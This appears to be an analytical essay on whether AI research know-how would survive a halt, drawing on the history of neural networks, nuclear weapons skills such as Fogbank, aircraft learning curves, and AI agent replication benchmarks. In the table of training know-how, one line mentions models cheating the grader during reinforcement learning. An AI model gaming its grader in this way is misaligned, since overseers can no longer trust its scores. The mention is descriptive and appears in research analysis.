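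Paul Werbos developed backpropagation independently at Harvard in about 1971, this time for neural networks. His committee doubted that it would work, and later told him it was too simple for a doctorate. Minsky declined to support him because biologists held that a neuron sends only ones and zeros, but backpropagation requires units whose output varies smoothly. Werbos eventually used the method to forecast political trends and received his doctorate in 1974, but he struggled until about 1982 to publish its application to neural networks.

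David Rumelhart, a psychologist, rediscovered backpropagation in 1982 without knowing about Werbos. He became curious about neural networks at a conference in 1979 and set out to read everything he could find about them with two colleagues, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton. They had a 1962 book by Frank Rosenblatt, who had tried to send errors backwards by rules of thumb, and a rule by Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff for training a single layer. Rumelhart extended that rule to several layers. Hinton told him it would get stuck on mediocre solutions, and preferred a method of his own. After more than a year of trouble with that method, Hinton tried backpropagation, and his 1986 *Nature* paper with Rumelhart made it famous. Synced (2020) reported that Hinton has since called it "completely wrong" to say that he invented backpropagation.

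Publishing an idea does not guarantee that the people who need it will find it. Backpropagation had been in print for twelve years when Rumelhart worked it out for himself, because he did not know where to look for it. But he solved the problem within about three years of first taking an interest in it, and he counted at least three independent discoveries. Losing track of the idea delayed the field somewhat, but did not prevent researchers from rediscovering it.

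Widrow's career suggests that expertise can also survive a long break. He and Hoff spent years trying to train networks with two adjustable layers, failed, and left the subject in the 1960s. When Widrow heard about backpropagation in the 1980s, he started writing papers on neural networks again.

### Convolutional networks and LSTMs

Researchers never lost track of convolutional networks in the same way. These networks apply the same small pattern detector at every position in an image, so they need far fewer weights. Kunihiko Fukushima introduced the basic design in 1979. Alex Waibel combined it with backpropagation for speech in 1987, and Yann LeCun's team improved it for images from 1989. Convolutional networks became popular only after 2011, when a version from Schmidhuber's group that ran on graphics processors (GPUs, chips made for video games) began to win image-recognition contests.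 A similar network called AlexNet won the best-known contest, ImageNet, in September 2012, 33 years after Fukushima's design.

The LSTM survived because of a single research group, which also improved it over the years. In 1991 Schmidhuber's student Sepp Hochreiter showed that networks with many layers learn badly because the error signal usually shrinks or explodes as it travels back through them. He and Schmidhuber described the LSTM in a 1995 report and a 1997 paper. It has a memory that carries the signal across many steps. Later students added the modern version's "forget gate" around 2000 and a training method for speech and handwriting in 2006. LSTMs won three handwriting contests in 2009, and Google's translation service ran on them by 2016, shortly before the Transformer displaced them.

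One experiment comes close to being a time leap test for neural networks. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained plain networks by backpropagation on a graphics card, which ran the main calculations 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. Their best network misread 0.35 per cent of the test digits, while the best earlier systems, which used more complex methods, misread 0.39 and 0.40 per cent. Training the network took 114.5 hours, and would have taken more than six months at a fortieth of the speed.

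Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms. Their learning algorithm had been in print for forty years, and it outperformed newer methods without a theoretical breakthrough. Their method was not entirely old, though, because they also randomly distorted the training images to create more examples, partly with a technique from 2003.

### The hardware lottery

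In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example of an idea that lost is neural networks, during what she calls the "lost decades". Training them mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, which means doing many simple calculations at once, but the processors of the time carried out instructions one after another and had to fetch data through a narrow channel. Some laboratories built special chips for neural networks, but too few people bought them to fund the next version. The main AI programming languages, LISP and Prolog, were also a handicap because they were suited to logic.

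Chipmakers developed the GPU for games and films, but it happened to be good at the calculations that neural networks need, which ended the wait for suitable hardware. According to Hooker, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores for an image-recognition task in 2012, and a year later another team needed two cores and four GPUs for the same task.

Her account fits the years after 1986 well. Backpropagation was famous by then and the basic design of the convolutional network existed, but large networks were still impractical. LeCun agrees about the general pattern, and in *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019) he calls the history of neural networks "inextricable" from that of hardware.

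Slow hardware explains the years before 1986 less well. Hinton tested backpropagation on a mid-1980s computer with a program he wrote in a weekend. Slow computers may have discouraged people in the 1970s, and Minsky later said as much, but Werbos's troubles came mainly from what his colleagues believed about neurons and learning. The two causes are hard to separate, because researchers with plentiful computing power could have tested those beliefs. *Backstory of backpropagation* suggests they would have found that getting stuck on a mediocre solution does little harm in a large network.

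Mistaken beliefs also held people back after the hardware had arrived. Researchers trained small networks on GPUs in 2004, and the chipmaker Nvidia made GPUs much easier to program in 2007. Yet until 2010 many specialists thought that deep networks needed a preliminary stage of training. The field therefore took six years to exploit suitable hardware, counting from 2004, or three, counting from 2007. This delay helps in assessing the know-how argument, which is that people will be unable to use the hardware when it comes.

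Hooker's account also complicates the argument's first premise, that hardware keeps improving during a halt, because the hardware has to be the right kind. Ordinary processors became about a thousand times as powerful between 1980 and 2010, but large neural networks remained impractical on them. A halt that still let people run existing models would probably keep suitable chips on the market, because running a model takes the same kind of arithmetic as training one. Such chips would make it easier to resume today's methods than to discover different ones. For example, Hooker reports that an unusual design called a capsule network runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs.

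### What a remnant can preserve

An obvious objection to using this history is that research never stopped. Rumelhart became interested in neural networks through people who were still working on them, at a conference whose organiser knew many of the other researchers. The LSTM passed from teacher to student within one group. Somebody else might have invented it without that group, but there is no evidence of how long that would have taken. Histories are also biased because they leave out good ideas that were lost and never rediscovered.

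Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he could not get parts that were precise enough. According to Hooker, no continuous path led from his ideas at his death in 1871 to modern computing. Engineers rediscovered his main ideas, such as memory and conditional branching, about a century after his design, when electronics made them practical. This supports the view that ideas return when the hardware is ready. But it is only one case, and it concerns principles that fit on a few pages rather than the skill of making a large machine work.

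The small groups of the lean years also had an easier job than their successors would have under a halt. NETtalk, one of the most celebrated networks of 1986, had 18,629 weights. Even in 2010, Cireşan and colleagues' record-breaking network needed only one desktop computer with a graphics card, so a few people could practise every part of the work on equipment that a university could afford. If a halt today allowed small experiments, a similar group could preserve small-scale methods, but it could not practise running a training job across thousands of chips.

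In another respect, a halt now would leave people better placed than the early neural network researchers were. Much of the earlier delay came from doubt. Werbos could not persuade his committee, Hinton argued against backpropagation before he adopted it, and specialists underestimated plain deep networks until 2010. People who restarted research after a halt would already know that large neural networks work, and roughly how, so recovering the method would take a much narrower search than Rumelhart's.

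## Do societies forget how to build things they stop building?

The third premise of the know-how argument is that know-how decays when research stops. Neural networks are a poor test of this because some people always kept working on them. Work on other technologies has come closer to stopping completely. Governments have closed the only plant that made a material and stopped testing weapons they meant to keep, and the United States went 35 years without starting to build a nuclear power plant. When people resumed such work, they usually found that they had lost some of the know-how.

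### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that society could lose some of the knowledge needed to design nuclear weapons, contrary to the common belief that somebody will always know how to make them. Their reason was that designing a bomb takes tacit knowledge, which exists only in people. If design work stopped and the designers trained no successors, that knowledge would die with them, perhaps within two generations. Later engineers could still make nuclear weapons, but even with the old drawings they would have to reinvent part of the technology. The evidence, reprinted with the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), comes from the first bomb project, interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories, and the countries that built bombs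 later.

The first atomic bomb project, at Los Alamos in New Mexico, began in 1943 with much of the physics already done. Robert Oppenheimer, who became its director, had guessed a year earlier that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people. Less than three years later, it had a technical staff of about 3,000.

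The planners had underestimated the engineering. They expected to buy a gun that would shoot one piece of uranium or plutonium into another, but no existing gun was fast and light enough, so they had to design one. Then they found that plutonium from reactors gave off stray neutrons, which would have set off a gun-type bomb too early. The alternative was implosion, in which shaped explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. Nobody had ever needed such precise explosives, and workers had to learn to cast them without cracks or bubbles. The laboratory used more than 20,000 castings in eighteen months of trials.

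By the late 1980s, bomb design had become more routine, and designers relied on computer programs of up to a million lines. They told MacKenzie and Spinardi that these programs captured 95 per cent of the physics at best and sometimes only half. They thought a prediction of explosive power was pretty good if the test came within 25 per cent of it. A new designer took about five years to become useful, and the country had about fifty to seventy good designers. One designer had tried and failed to put the knowledge into a classified textbook.

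Two facts weaken this testimony somewhat. Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a motive to stress skills that only testing could maintain. Most had also worked on compact modern weapons with little margin for error, whereas simpler, heavier bombs tolerate larger errors. MacKenzie replies that even the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge.

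### Copying a bomb from drawings

Having drawings did not make the atomic bomb easy for later countries to build. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist spying for the Soviet Union, handed over a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb that the United States later dropped on Nagasaki. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet designers trying to copy it, asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not much reduced the volume of experiments.

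Britain had more help, because over twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They compiled a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the work. But none of them knew how to make a crucible that could hold molten plutonium without reacting with it. Their explosive castings also shrank unevenly, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

MacKenzie's chronology of the five best-documented national programmes shows how long each took:

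| Country | Start of programme | First atomic bomb test | First hydrogen bomb test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 1952 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 1953 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 1957 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 1968 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 1967 |

No later country built its first atomic bomb as quickly as the United States had. But three of the four other countries that went on to build hydrogen bombs made that step faster than the United States. MacKenzie infers that tacit knowledge may matter most for the first step, building an atomic bomb.

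The comparison is rough, because every country in the table also had to produce its own uranium or plutonium, which took far more people and money than designing the bomb. Budgets and urgency also differed. The second American weapons laboratory, founded at Livermore in California in 1952, is a better test because it had access to the national stock of bomb material and all of Los Alamos's documents. But relations between the two laboratories were bad, and few of Livermore's staff had designed a weapon before. Its first two tests, in 1953, both failed, and the first explosion was so weak that it left the tower holding the bomb standing. Livermore had its first success in March 1955, two and a half years after it opened. Some of that delay came from its choice to try a new design instead of copying a proven one.

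Buying equipment did not remove the need for skill. Iraq bought vacuum furnaces, high-speed cameras and a press for shaping explosives, and collected much of the published physics. After about fifteen years of work, it still had no final design for a nuclear weapon in 1991, partly because it lacked skilled people. It had also lost a reactor to an Israeli air raid.

None of these teams had forgotten how to build a bomb, because none had ever known. But a country that kept its documents and lost its designers would be in much the same position as the Soviet team in 1945, which took four years to build one.

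MacKenzie and Spinardi nevertheless expected that nuclear weapons would be easier to develop a second time, because people would know it was possible. The German and Soviet governments had doubted this until 1945. After Hiroshima, the Soviet government turned a modest research effort into an all-out programme. Soviet scientists also knew that both uranium and plutonium bombs worked, so they could concentrate on plutonium.

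Related industries would preserve some of the skills needed to build nuclear weapons. Engineers in nuclear power work with the same metals and do similar neutron calculations, and makers of anti-tank weapons know how to shape an explosion. A crude bomb might also need less skill than the elaborate programmes used. Mackenzie and Spinardi wrote in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their study, that South Africa had taken such short cuts to some extent.

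### Fogbank

The United States lost knowledge it needed to make Fogbank, the code name for a secret material in some of its warheads. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s for the W76, a warhead carried by submarine missiles. In the early 1990s the government decided to end production and dismantle the facility. In 2000 it began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed Fogbank again.

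*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes the restart of Fogbank production. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge, had kept few records of how its predecessors made Fogbank, and almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. The NNSA planned to open a new facility in March 2005 and spend two years relearning the process, but the facility opened about a year late. In March 2007, the agency found problems in the final batches and launched an emergency effort to fix them. It still finished the first refurbished warhead a year behind schedule, in September 2008.

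The overrun came to $69 million. Fixing the production problems cost $22 million and developing a substitute material cost $23 million. The remaining $24 million paid to keep the assembly plant and its technicians ready while they waited.

A 2009 article from Los Alamos, quoted in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, traces the trouble to an impurity that the warhead needed. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, but their version came out purer than the original, without that impurity. The old process had supplied it by itself, so its operators had not needed to add it on purpose.

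The NNSA said that it had never lost the recipe for Fogbank and that the retirement of experienced staff had only made it harder to build a new plant. Its statement is reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). The two accounts are closer than they sound, because the agency had a recipe but following it did not produce usable Fogbank.

The relearning went roughly to plan, though the episode is often told as a warning about lost knowledge. The facility opened in about March 2006, and the NNSA was producing good Fogbank by the spring of 2008, taking the two years it had originally allowed. GAO blames the delay largely on management, because the year lost in opening the facility matches the year lost on the warhead. The $69 million was about 2 per cent of the programme's estimated cost. *Curating the Stockpile*, by the pro-disarmament group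 Nuclear Watch New Mexico, concludes that the agency only had to give the problem some priority.

Better computers also helped Los Alamos work around the lost skill. In 2000, the lab could not simulate a warhead well enough to show that a substitute for Fogbank would work. By 2007, its models had improved, and it began to develop a substitute.

Production of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, has been slower to resume despite much better records. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made up to 2,000 a year until it stopped in 1989. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes the hundreds of boxes of laboratory notebooks, welding procedures and technical drawings it left behind. Almost twenty years passed before Los Alamos National Laboratory delivered another pit certified for the stockpile. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapon "Pit" Production* counts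 only 29 made for the stockpile since 1989, and points to limits on floor space and on how much plutonium the Los Alamos building may hold. The main obstacle was therefore the lack of a factory, rather than of instructions.

### Stockpile stewardship

The United States has also tried to preserve weapons skills deliberately. It stopped testing nuclear weapons in the early 1990s but kept the weapons, and Congress ordered a programme, called stockpile stewardship, to maintain them without tests. *Preparing for the Future* (Vaughan, 2005) lists studying how warheads age, inspecting them and refurbishing them among the programme's main elements.

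The programme gives designers related work in place of full tests. They set off implosions without a nuclear explosion, photograph them with powerful X-rays, and run simulations. Gusterson (2005) describes them training new scientists to maintain devices they could not test, reinterpreting test data from the 1950s and 1960s, and worrying that a new glue might stop an old weapon working. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) still has an archive and training programmes dedicated to preserving and passing on knowledge.

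An earlier pause in testing shows why such a programme might be necessary. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons for three years from 1958. Designers interviewed by MacKenzie and Spinardi recalled that senior people left and that the younger ones came to trust whatever results their computer programs produced. After testing resumed, one test showed that the designers had badly underestimated how ageing affects a weapon. They had lost some of their ability to judge when their programs and physics might be wrong.

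Stewardship may not have solved this problem. Without a full test, nobody can check whether the current designers' judgment is as good as their predecessors'. At a 1993 discussion in Los Alamos, one participant warned that plenty of people would be willing to certify weapons without testing them.

The programme also protects only the skills it exercises. Fogbank and pit production both lapsed around the time it began, and the people who knew how to make Fogbank kept leaving during the programme. A government that wanted to preserve AI skills during a halt would also have to choose which skills to keep in practice.

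### How fast does a production line forget?

Aircraft production provides a more exact measurement, because manufacturers record the hours of labour each aircraft takes. In most models of learning by doing, a factory's experience is the number of units it has built, and each doubling of that number cuts the hours per unit by a fixed percentage. That number can never fall, so under these models the hours per unit should never rise.

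At Lockheed they did. The economist Lanier Benkard, in a study published in 2000, examined the labour needed to build the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-bodied airliner of the 1970s and early 1980s. When orders fell in the middle of the 1970s, Lockheed cut production, and each aircraft began to take more work. Benkard therefore let experience decay in his model:

experience this month = δ × experience last month + aircraft built last month.

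The value of δ that best fit the recorded hours was about 0.96, which means that Lockheed lost about 4 per cent of its experience every month, or nearly 40 per cent a year. Benkard also found that experience with one version of the aircraft carried over only partly to the next. Staff turnover is a likely reason for the forgetting, since the company laid off workers when orders fell.

If that rate continued after a complete stop, a production line would keep about 9 per cent of its experience after five years and less than 1 per cent after ten. This is an extrapolation, because Lockheed slowed production rather than stopping it for years. Experience in this model determines how much labour an aircraft takes, not whether the company could build one. A line that had lost all its experience would need as much labour as it did for the first aircraft, but it would still have finished drawings,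 tools and a design known to fly.

### Reactors after a 35-year gap

No company began building a new nuclear power plant in the United States between 1978 and 2013. In 2013 work began on four reactors, two in Georgia and two in South Carolina, all using a new Westinghouse design, the AP1000. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017, and the owners of the South Carolina reactors abandoned them. The first Georgia reactor, Vogtle 3, entered service in 2023, about seven years late, and the two Georgia reactors together cost more than twice the original estimate.

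Lost skill was part of the trouble, because many suppliers and construction crews had never worked on a nuclear plant. But China had been building reactors throughout this period, and its first AP1000, begun in 2009, still took nine years, compared with ten for Vogtle 3. So much of the delay must have come from the new design, which was unfinished when construction started. American nuclear knowledge had not disappeared during the gap, either. Utilities continued to run about a hundred reactors, and in 2016 they finished one they had started in 1973.

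Two of the four attempts failed, so a restart after a long gap can be expensive and uncertain. But in building one reactor, the builders relearned some of what the industry had lost. The US Department of Energy estimated that the second Georgia reactor cost markedly less than the first.

### Can a society be too small to remember?

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich offered a general theory of skill loss in 2004. In his model, each new generation tries to copy its most skilled member. Most learners fall short, but a few get lucky or find an improvement and do better than their teacher. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be. The average skill changes in each generation by

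−α + β(0.577 + ln N),

where α measures how far a typical copy falls short, β measures how much copies vary, and N is the number of learners who share a teacher. Skill declines if N is below e^(α/β − 0.577). If α/β is 7, for example, the group needs about 600 learners to hold steady. For a harder skill with a ratio of 9, it needs about 4,500. A small population can therefore keep simple skills while it loses difficult ones, even if nobody stops practising them.

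Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Around 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. Over several thousand years, bone tools had disappeared from the archaeological record, and people had stopped eating most fish. Henrich attributed these changes to isolation, which had left too few people learning from one another.

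The anthropologist Dwight Read objected in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools suited their way of life. He argued that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends more on how risky their food supply is than on population size. Krist Vaesen and colleagues added in 2016 that models of this kind rely on doubtful assumptions, such as that learners can recognise and copy the most skilled person. They also argued that the evidence does not consistently link large populations with complex technology. The Tasmanians may have given up some skills because they no longer found them worthwhile.

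The objections make Tasmania a weaker example of forgetting, but they don't undermine the model's logic where its assumptions hold. The model fits a craft that people learn only by watching a master, but it fits modern engineering less well because written records let learners copy people they have never met, including people who have died.

### What decides how much a society loses

The length of a gap matters mainly because people leave during it. In the decade or so between the end of W76 production and the decision to refurbish the warhead, the few people who knew how to make Fogbank scattered. Retirements alone could deprive a field with fifty good designers of its expertise. A field with tens of thousands of practitioners would probably take much longer to lose all its experience, though the best teams might break up early.

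Records shorten the search, but they omit whatever people didn't notice or didn't bother to write down, such as the impurity in Fogbank. MacKenzie's interviewees gave another example, from a bonding process for a cruise missile warhead. Workers had to remove every trace of oxide from a metal surface. They judged this by eye, watching for the surface to turn shiny and then slightly hazy, because none of the instruments they tried worked better.

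The ability to do calculations is much easier to preserve than craft skill of this kind. In 1944 a group at Los Alamos spent weeks working through a model of implosion on mechanical calculators. Fifty years later, anyone could buy a computer as fast as those the weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s, along with commercial versions of some of their programs. AI research should be more like calculation than metalwork in this respect, since most of it is done in software.

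Relearning is also easier if someone else has kept doing related work. The NNSA drew on private industry as well as its own laboratories to solve its Fogbank problems, and the American reactor builders could learn from plants that were still running. A halt that covered every country and every related industry would remove this source of help. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament irreversible. Governments would also have to dismantle the institutions and supplies that support a weapons programme, and change how people think about the weapons.

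These cases strongly support the third premise of the know-how argument, if it means that a society soon loses the ability to build something immediately and at the old cost. They give much less support to the fourth premise, that people cannot quickly rebuild what they have lost. Relearning Fogbank took about two years in the new plant. American companies took ten years to complete a reactor after a 35-year gap, but much of that time was due to the new design. The sample is biased, though, because governments and companies wanted these things back and paid heavily for them. There is no record of how hard it would have been to recover skills that nobody tried to recover.

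Knowing something is possible helps people do it again, but it can also make them careless. In 2000 the NNSA dropped the idea of a substitute for Fogbank because it was confident it could repeat what its predecessors had done. The agency had already warned, in its review of an earlier warhead programme, that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" was often wrong.

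## How much AI know-how would survive in papers, code and trained models?

To resume AI research after a halt, engineers would need more than the idea of the Transformer. They would have to choose a detailed design, prepare trillions of words of text, keep thousands of chips working together for months, and work out why a model stopped improving. AI companies publish only part of what they know about this work, and some of that knowledge is hard to put into writing.

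### What it takes to build a frontier model

The table divides the know-how for six parts of the work. The division is a judgement, because companies do not publish lists of their secrets.

| Part of the work | Public | Secret but recorded | Tacit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture (the design of the network) | Nearly everything | The newest changes at leading companies | Little |
| Training recipe (settings and stages) | Working recipes for older models | Current recipes and the results of many test runs | A sense of which small-scale results will hold at full size |
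| Data preparation | Large data sets and the usual ways of filtering them | The best filters, and text that companies bought or generated | Some judgement of what good data looks like |
| Reinforcement learning | The basic method and many small examples | Most practice tasks and the programs that grade them | Noticing when a model is cheating the grader |
| Running very large clusters | General software and some engineering reports | Software that companies wrote for their own data centres | A lot |
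| Diagnosing failed runs | A few logs | Most logs and internal discussions | Most of the skill |

Knowledge of model architecture would survive best. A company that lets people download a model's weights has to reveal its design too, because otherwise nobody could run it. In August 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3.8, an open-weight (downloadable) model with 2.4 trillion learned numbers. The Qwen team's page for the model gives the number of layers and the size and arrangement of their parts, but not the training data or recipe, so even a generous release preserves the model better than the knowledge of how to train it.

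The basic method of reinforcement learning is also public, and using it no longer takes a large company. *Athanor* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents (language models that can run programs and work through long tasks) carried out the later stages of training from start to finish, using public data and about $12,000 worth of computing. The clearest limit was that the agents' ideas were not varied enough.

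Running a large cluster is harder to learn from documents. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 covers 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, during which unexpected faults, mostly in the hardware, interrupted the job 419 times, or about once every three hours. The report explains how Meta's engineers automated most of the recovery, but a newcomer with different machines would face different faults. Few companies have released anything like the logbook Meta published in 2022 for an earlier model, OPT-175B, in which engineers noted crashes, restarts and changes of settings as they worked.

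OpenAI's September report *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how this kind of skill has passed between people. Several teams held office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, apparently because researchers were asking coding agents instead, and one team stopped holding sessions. Agents leave transcripts of what they tried, which puts some tacit knowledge into a form that computers can store. But fewer people now practise the skill, so if a halt took the agents away, people might have less of it left.

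### Rebuilding from papers and code

Papers alone are an incomplete guide, even for experts. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could replicate the results of 20 papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference by writing all the code themselves, without seeing the original. The researchers who wrote each paper helped break the work into small requirements, 8,316 in total. A language model marked each one as passed or failed, and a weighted average gave a score out of 100 per cent.

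The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 per cent. Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who held or were studying for doctorates in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best human attempts reached 41.4 per cent after 48 hours, compared with 26.6 per cent for OpenAI's o1. Each replication takes an expert at least several days, so the human score reflects the limited time more than the limits of what people can do. The papers also left things out, so Starace and colleagues had to add clarifications from the original researchers, who might not be around to ask after a long halt.

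Newer models do much better on a cheaper version of the test, which checks whether the code looks right but not whether it reproduces the results. In 2025, o1 scored 43.4 per cent on this version. By August 2026, according to Qwen, Qwen3.8-Max scored 93.0 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol 90.5 and Claude Fable 5 88.8. These later tests used a different judge and a different set-up for the agents, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise. The scores are less informative about whether models can get experiments to work, because results on the two versions were only weakly correlated in 2025.

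Code is a better record than a paper, and a second test started from code. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, used the public speed contest for training small language models. In each of 19 tasks, an agent received the program behind one record and tried to reach the next. Its score was the share of the human improvement that it recovered:

(old record time − agent's time) / (old record time − new record time).

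Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20 per cent. OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40 per cent when it had an outline of the new program, and 46 per cent when it also had a description and a short paper explaining the change.

Zhao and colleagues then made the agent build each record on its own version of the last one, as people rebuilding a field would have to. It recovered about 60 per cent of the first improvement, 20 per cent of the second and none of the third. Small errors in the early steps made the later steps harder. This is a serious warning about relying on written records, although the agents were from early 2025 and had only hours to work.

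The same contest also shows how useful old records can be. METR (2026) classified the ideas behind a 31-fold speedup. Contestants gained 6.7-fold from ideas they imported from elsewhere, 3.0-fold from ideas they adapted, and 1.6-fold from ideas they invented. Most of the progress came from people who knew what others had already found and could make it work in a new setting.

### A record that can do research

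Researchers can still use an old trained AI model as an assistant. It can explain a method in a forgotten paper, translate old code into a new programming language, and run some of the experiments itself. Engineers can take apart an old warhead or airliner to see how it was built, but they can't use it to do any of the work of building another.

A trained model is also easy to store. At two bytes per number, Qwen3.8 would take up 4.8 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Its download page showed 978 downloads in a month, so a fire or a bankruptcy would not destroy every copy. Running a model that large takes a lot of hardware, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year earlier or less.

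A newer version of the speedrunning test gives some idea of how much research skill the weights contain. For *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the AI start-up Prime Intellect gave 18 models a training program and told them that a better method existed. The models had no internet access and had to reduce the number of training steps from 3,290. The human record was 2,600. Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82 per cent of the gap, and the open-weight Kimi K3 closed 52 per cent. Most of the others closed less than 30 per cent.

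None of the models found a fundamentally new method. Everything that worked resembled something in the literature, and because the contest is public, some models may have learned parts of the answer during training. That matters less here than it would in a test of originality, because a society trying to recover lost methods would benefit from a model that had already learned them.

Good models differed from bad ones in how they ran experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after one failure, even when their own bug had caused it. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests, worked out how much results varied by chance, and went back to rejected ideas when the rest of the program had changed. This is close to what people mean by tacit skill in research, and some of it now exists in files that anyone can copy. But the task involved a very small model on eight chips and had a clear numerical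 score, so it did not test the skills needed to build a frontier model.

### What the agents cannot yet do

Evidence from real work at OpenAI is less encouraging. The company's November follow-up to the September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, so the rates depend on that choice as well as on the agents' ability.

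Reliability falls even on shorter tasks. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, agents at OpenAI succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes, after an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. Agents at Google reach that rate only on tasks of about nine minutes. An agent that fails often can still be useful if someone checks its work, and OpenAI's researchers value their agents highly. They were asked what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of the people on their team.

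The rates for different kinds of work suggest which human skills would be missed most:

| Kind of task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

The second and fourth figures come from a Russian account of the report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Agents do well at monitoring or explaining an existing system but worse at setting one up, which would be most of the work after a halt.

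Reinforcement learning also depends on serving code, because the model has to produce huge numbers of practice answers during training, and slow or faulty serving software holds up everything else. But people would keep their skill with serving code through any halt that let companies go on selling access to their models. Agents can also help with this work even when they cannot finish it alone. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to improve its serving software and cut serving costs by 20 per cent.

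The know-how for launching very large training runs and building practice environments is more at risk of being lost, because a halt on research would stop people doing either and agents usually fail at them. Judgement about what to try is also at risk. According to the same Russian account, researchers credited people with most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models, although some pretraining specialists said they had developed ideas together with an agent.

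### Does secrecy matter?

The history of reasoning models suggests that the public record is only slightly behind what leading companies know, even when they keep their best methods secret. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, hid the model's full reasoning from users, and did not publish its training method. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which Epoch AI describes as a rival to o1 at a thirtieth of the price. DeepSeek published the model's weights and explained how it had trained the model.

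Open-weight models have usually taken somewhat longer to catch up. SemiAnalysis finds that they matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, 16 months after its release, and GPT-4o in December 2024, after seven months. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of general ability. The lag is longer in some fields, such as cybersecurity, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026.

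Public tests may also overstate how good open models are, because developers can prepare for them. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models lag closed ones by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Even with the longer lag, if every leading company deleted its closed models on the first day of a halt, the remaining open models would be about as good as the best models of the year before.

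The lags are weaker evidence that knowledge of methods would survive a halt, because DeepSeek's researchers were in constant practice, had suitable chips and knew from o1 that the approach worked. Rivals can also hire each other's staff and train their models on a leading model's answers. People restarting the field after a long halt would lack practised teams, though they could still train new models on the answers of stored ones.

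### How the know-how could still disappear

Companies that stop research have little reason to pay to store old test results, and a bankrupt company may have nobody to look after them. Failed experiments rarely appear in papers, so without these records a new team could have the final recipe and still waste months on ideas that an earlier team had rejected. Secret records would also be hard to use without the people who wrote them. For example, a note to lower a setting when a certain curve rises is useful only to someone who knows which curve to watch and how much to lower the setting.

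When engineers disperse, the skills needed to run a computing cluster are especially hard to preserve, because no single engineer has all of them. One person knows the network, another the storage, another the software that divides a model among chips. Even if a restarted company hired them all, they might still need time to learn to work together on new machines.

Old software might also stop working. Qwen3.8's page gives a few lines of code for running the model, but that code relies on large software libraries that programmers update constantly and that are written for certain chips. Researchers had trouble recovering SAT solvers, which are much simpler programs, after only twenty years. A stored model may not be able to help, either. Zhao and colleagues gave agents the documentation for a programming tool released at about the time their training data ended, and the agents did slightly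 worse with the documentation than without it.

Still, this problem looks easier to solve than the others. The weights are a list of numbers and the architecture is a published set of calculations, so a competent programmer can write a new program to run them. Companies already do this whenever they adopt a new chip. OpenAI tested its own chip, Jalapeño, with its frontier models and found that the chip's advantage over the comparison system grew. Alibaba set an earlier model to optimise code for unfamiliar hardware, and *Qwen3.7-Max Ran for 35 Hours on Unknown Hardware* reports a tenfold speedup. Both tests took place while plenty of people understood the hardware, so they show that the work is feasible now, but not that it would be easy in thirty years.

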